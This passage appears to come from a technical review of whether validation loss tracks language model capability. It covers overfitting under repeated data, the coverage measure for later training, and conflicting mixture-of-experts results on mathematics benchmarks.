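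Validation loss can also get worse while benchmark accuracy improves. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary, non-diffusion language model with one billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Validation loss eventually began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks continued to improve.

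In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, so only the differences between options matter. Suppose there are two options:

| | Loss on the right option | Loss on the wrong option | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3.0 | 2.9 | Wrong |
| Later checkpoint | 3.5 | 3.7 | Right |

The later checkpoint has a higher loss on the right option but answers correctly. Ni and colleagues observed this pattern on average, with the loss on right options rising after overfitting began but the loss on wrong options rising more. They suggest that repeated data makes a model too confident about some pieces of text, which raises the loss a lot but leaves most of its choices unchanged. Similarly, the diffusion robot policies' validation loss rose while the error in their commands stayed level or fell.

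The result is also a counterexample to the correspondence in its simplest form. A loss that falls and then rises passes through the same value twice, so two checkpoints of one model can have the same architecture, training data and loss but different accuracy. The experiments that support the correspondence would not have shown this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Small-Scale Experiments* used up to about 40, drawn from a collection large enough to avoid repetition.

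Overfitting eventually reduces benchmark accuracy. The ordinary model trained for 192 passes over half a billion tokens lost accuracy, but well after its validation loss had started to rise. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss can therefore be too early.

### What later training needs

Developers rarely release a language model straight after its main training. They usually train it further, often by having it generate several answers to a question and reinforcing the good ones. This can only work if good answers turn up among the samples. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy is a poor measure of whether they will, and proposes a quantity called coverage. For a budget of N samples, it depends on

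Pr[ p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a question and y a good answer to it, drawn from the data. This is the probability of meeting an answer that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. A smaller value means better coverage.

Suppose each question has one right answer. Model A always gives that answer a probability of 1%. Model B gives it 50% on nine questions out of ten and a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the tenth.

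| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer, in nats | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Questions answered correctly in one attempt | 1% | 45% |
| Questions with a right answer among 500 samples | 99% | 90% |

Models A and B have the same loss, but B is far more useful immediately, while A gives later training right answers to reinforce on nearly every question. B would never produce a right answer on a tenth of the questions. The loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a few extremely low ones can offset good predictions everywhere else. Coverage depends only on whether each probability is high enough to produce a right answer within the sampling budget.

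The paper argues against using cross-entropy to predict how well the next stage will go, but not against training with next-token prediction. It proves that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and that good coverage can require less data than low cross-entropy does, especially when answers are long.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different conditions. The evidence that equal loss means equal capability is strongest for models trained on each piece of data about once and tested on short questions similar to their training text. Those conditions don't include repeating the data many times, testing on much longer inputs, or measuring success after further training.

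The mixture-of-experts results are harder to reconcile with the correspondence between loss and capability. Nakamura and colleagues kept the training data fixed, as the correspondence requires, and still found that models with equal loss differed in mathematics. They also produced similar gaps by changing only the learning rate or the initial weights, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimiser settings, including the learning rate, made almost no difference.

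The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested different skills. Mayilvahanan's benchmarks mostly cover commonsense and knowledge, and none requires a worked solution to a math problem. Both groups tested models on HellaSwag, and in both studies the results followed the loss closely. They disagree about GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right in a row.

Skill alone cannot explain everything, because the two mixture-of-experts studies disagree. At equal loss, Jelassi and colleagues found a difference in factual knowledge but not in mathematics, and Nakamura and colleagues found the reverse. Jelassi's team compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, while Nakamura's compared mixture-of-experts models with one another. Jelassi's team trained separate models for mathematics and measured their perplexity on mathematical text. Nakamura's models were trained on a mixture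 of text, so better predictions on other text could lower the average loss while mathematics got worse. If this explains the disagreement, equal loss is more informative when the held-out text resembles the task.

*Small-Scale Experiments* recommends checking the correspondence on a few benchmarks before relying on it. That check would probably have missed the decline in mathematics. The benchmarks must be easy enough for very small models to show some ability, and a model with a few million parameters can solve hardly any GSM8K problems.
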